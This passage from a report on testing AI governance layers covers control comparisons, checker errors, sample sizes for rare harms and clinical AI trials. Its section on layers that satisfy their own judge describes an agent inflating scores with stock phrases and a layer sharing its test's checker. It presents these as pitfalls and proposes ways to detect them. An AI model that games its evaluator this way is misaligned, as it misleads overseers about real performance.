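|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic second attempt | 199 | 10 | 12 | 108 |
| Governance layer | 206 | 3 | 57 | 63 |

The generic attempt gained 12 answers and lost 10. The other 307 cases had the same result both times, so they give no reason to prefer either version. If the second attempt made no real difference, each of the 22 changed cases would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

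**p = 2 × P(at least 12 heads in 22 tosses) = 2 × 0.416 = 0.83**

A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven 83% of the time, so the result is no evidence that asking again helped. The same calculation for the layer's 57 to 3 split gives a p-value of about 6 in 100 trillion. The prompts aren't fully independent because some share templates, but that could hardly explain the layer's result.

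Unchanged cases still affect the size of the effect, because the net gain is measured against all 329 answers. The generic attempt had a net gain of 2 answers, or 0.6 percentage points, and the layer had a net gain of 54, or 16.4 points.

The control used as many model calls as the layer, so a second call alone doesn't explain the layer's gain. But the layer differed from the control in two ways. It told the model which request had failed and what the target was, and it also controlled the length of the answer while the model wrote. Yuan ran only two of the four possible combinations:

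| Message to the model | Without length control | With length control |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 211 of 329 pass | Not tested |
| Names the failed request and its target | Not tested | 263 of 329 pass |

Either difference could explain the whole gain, or the model might need both. Running the two missing combinations would help settle this. The control also used only one wording and two models. With the reasoning model, the generic attempt gained 16 answers and lost 10 (p = 0.33), while the layer gained 53 and lost 6.

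### Errors in the measurements

All these counts depend on the checker. Yuan had Claude and GPT audit 214 of the original checker's verdicts, and they agreed on whether the checker was right in 187 cases. The worst results were for requirements about structure, such as the number of items or the presence of a title. By Claude's count, of 94 "violated" verdicts on such requirements:

- 49 were errors by the checker
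- 15 arose because the layer had misread the request
- 30 were right

For example, the checker sometimes treated the same word in traditional and simplified Chinese characters as two different words. The auditors found no checker errors in a sample of 60 "kept" verdicts, although the true error rate for those verdicts could be as high as about 5%.

The corrected checker was right on 173 of 176 audited items, compared with 114 for the original. But Yuan had used those items to find and fix the faults, so the higher figure probably overstates the checker's accuracy on new answers. The correction raised the bare model's score from 186 to 209, because the original checker had wrongly failed some of its answers, but the layer's advantage remained significant.

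Random errors usually make a real improvement look smaller. If the checker makes errors at the same rates with and without the layer, then:

**measured fall in violations = (share of violations caught − share of good answers flagged) × true fall**

Suppose a layer cuts the true violation rate from 8% to 4%. If a judge flags 80% of violations and 10% of good answers, the measured rate falls from 15.6% to 12.8%, a drop of 2.8 points instead of four.

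Bell and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4.1, with 50 people recruited online. The judge and the people agreed on whether an answer violated a principle in 89% of cases for one list of principles and 81% for the other, while the people agreed with each other in 85% and 80%. This is decent evidence that the judge is about as consistent as a person, but agreement can be high even when a judge misses every violation. If a person marked 8% of answers as violations, a judge that never flagged any would still agree with that person 92% of the time. A validation should therefore report how many violations the judge caught and how many good answers it flagged.

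For GPT-4.1-Mini on the 12 principles, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in violations runs from 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points. Bell and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling their pairs of answers, so this narrow interval accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but not for bias in the judge.

### When a layer satisfies its own judge

The judge's errors are more dangerous when the layer changes how often they happen. Suppose the true violation rate is 8% with and without the layer, but the layer causes the agent to write "after reviewing the evidence" in every reply. If that phrase cuts the share of violations the judge catches from 80% to 40%, the reported rate falls from 15.6% to 12.4%. This false improvement of 3.2 points is larger than the 2.8 points measured for the real improvement.

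A team that keeps whichever version of its layer scores best will also keep any habits that raise the judge's scores, even if nobody intends this. Bell and colleagues suspect that their judge gives higher scores to answers that name each principle. Reflect makes it easy for the model to pick up the judge's criteria, because the question the model answers about its own draft is almost the same as the one GPT-4.1 answers as the judge, with the same scale and pass mark.

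The overlap was even greater in the final version of *Logical AI OS*, where the layer and the test used the same rules for counting length. The layer leaves an answer alone when its checker passes it, so a test with the same checker is very unlikely to record a loss, meaning an answer that passed without the layer but failed with it. This helps to explain why the test recorded none. When Yuan rescored older answers with a checker the layer had not used, three losses appeared. Rewrites also often made answers worse in other ways, which neither checker measures.

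The shop can make its test more reliable by using a judge that played no part in building or running the layer, and by having people rate a sample of answers without knowing which version produced each one. It can also check the judge by adding "after reviewing the evidence" to a bad reply. If that changes the verdict from "fail" to "pass", the judge is not fit to compare the two versions.

### Why rare harms need so many cases

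A layer may exist mainly to prevent a mistake that rarely happens. Power is the chance that a trial detects a real difference of a given size. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm without and with the layer, a trial with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level needs roughly:

**cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

For a fall from 2% to 1%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases per group.

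| Harm without the layer | Harm with the layer | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 73,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

A shop with 1,000 refund requests a day could collect 4,600 cases in under a week. Finding out which refunds were wrong would take much longer, about 380 staff hours at five minutes per case.

Replaying the same cases through both versions reduces the number of cases needed. If the layer cuts the error rate from 2% to 1% without creating new errors, about 800 cases are enough. If it fixes errors in 1.5% of cases but creates new ones in 0.5%, the net improvement is the same, but the shop needs about 1,600. A replay can't show what customers would have done next, so the shop still needs separate groups to measure complaints or lost business.

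Separate groups need even more cases if the shop assigns managers, rather than individual refunds, to work with or without the layer, because one manager's decisions tend to resemble each other. With 90 cases per manager and a correlation of only 0.01 between decisions by the same manager, each group needs about 4,400 cases instead of 2,300.

Small tests are also poor evidence that a layer is safe. If no bad payment gets through in 300 test refunds, the true rate of bad payments could still be as high as 1% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

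### Evidence from the field

None of the studies of governance layers cited so far measured the consequences of real decisions in a field trial. Companies may have run such trials without publishing them. Outsiders can tally most of the results in *Logical AI OS* again from its published answers, but they can't run the layer on new cases because Yuan hasn't released its rules. He lists a test on unseen prompts, with the analysis fixed in advance, as future work.

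The closest evidence comes from studies of clinics where a model checked clinicians' work. This setup differs from a governance layer around a model because clinicians make different mistakes than models do and can ignore advice. But the studies measured several outcomes at once.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red one before continuing. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Independent physicians who read the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In ratings by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, the reductions were 19% and 22%.

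Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. During the study, the share of visits that started with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda, OpenAI and the local county, take this as a sign that clinicians improved. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a red signal.

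A randomised trial at the same company gives stronger evidence. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome, set in advance, was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that did not clear up.

| Outcome | With AI Consult, compared with without |
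|---|---|
| Experts judge the diagnosis appropriate | Odds 1.74 times as high |
| Experts judge the treatment plan appropriate | Odds 1.71 times as high |
| Patient is highly satisfied | No detectable difference |
| Treatment fails | 2.2% against 2.0%, with adjusted odds 0.77 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08) |

Better notes and plans did not detectably improve patients' health. The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool (102 failures, against 94 without it), but the adjusted odds were lower because the two groups had different mixes of clinics and clinicians. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which matches the adjusted odds rather than the raw count. A co-author told the reporter that a trial would need about 139,000 people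 to detect a meaningful difference.

Clinicians' responses to the warnings may partly explain this. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the alerts unjustified. The tool cost 4 cents per patient, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

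*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, shows how much the choice of judge matters. Health workers wrote a care plan, got feedback from a model and then revised the plan. An on-site physician examined and treated the same patient, then rated both versions without knowing which was which. Other physicians rated a sample using only the written notes.

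The physicians who had only the notes preferred the revised plans, but those who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but to add negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections. It did not significantly increase the number of these conditions they detected. The model's suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it, and health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones.

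A reader of the notes can't see a symptom that the health worker never recorded. Similarly, a manager can judge the wording of the refund agent's reply but can't tell from it whether the product works. The shop should therefore inspect some returned products instead of relying on ratings of the replies.

Abaluck and colleagues' software also had an error at first: it always showed physicians the unassisted plan before the assisted one. They therefore analysed the physicians' ratings from only 491 of the 660 visits, those after the correction. A team should check its random assignment on the first day of a trial, before it has hundreds of unusable cases.

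### What to report

The net gain alone doesn't show how many decisions the layer made worse. The shop should also report the share of initially correct decisions that the layer changed to wrong ones, and the share of good cases that it stopped by mistake. It should report the longest delays as well as the median, since a layer that barely delays most customers may keep a few waiting for hours.

Here is a completed checklist for an invented trial of the refund layer:

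| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Main outcome, fixed in advance | The final action matches the decision of two managers who have the inspection report |
| Cases | 2,000 past refunds that nobody used to build the layer, none excluded |
| Versions | Model, prompt, policy and rule set for every run |
| Right decisions | 1,900 for the bare model, 1,933 with the layer |
| Changed cases | 45 corrected, 12 made worse (p < 0.001) |
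| Harmful revisions | 12 of 1,900 right decisions (0.6%) |
| Errors that remained | 55 of 100 |
| False alarms | 160 of 1,900 good cases stopped (8.4%) |
| Other controls | Separate results for the better prompt, second attempt, equal compute and each removed part |
| Measurement error | A third manager rechecked 200 decisions and disagreed with 6 |
| Delay | Median 3 seconds, but more than 4 hours for 1 case in 20 |
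| Reviewer time | 8 hours for 240 stopped cases, or about 15 minutes for each net correct decision gained |
| Running cost | Tokens and fees per case, for every version |
| Real consequences | Not measured, because the trial replayed old cases |
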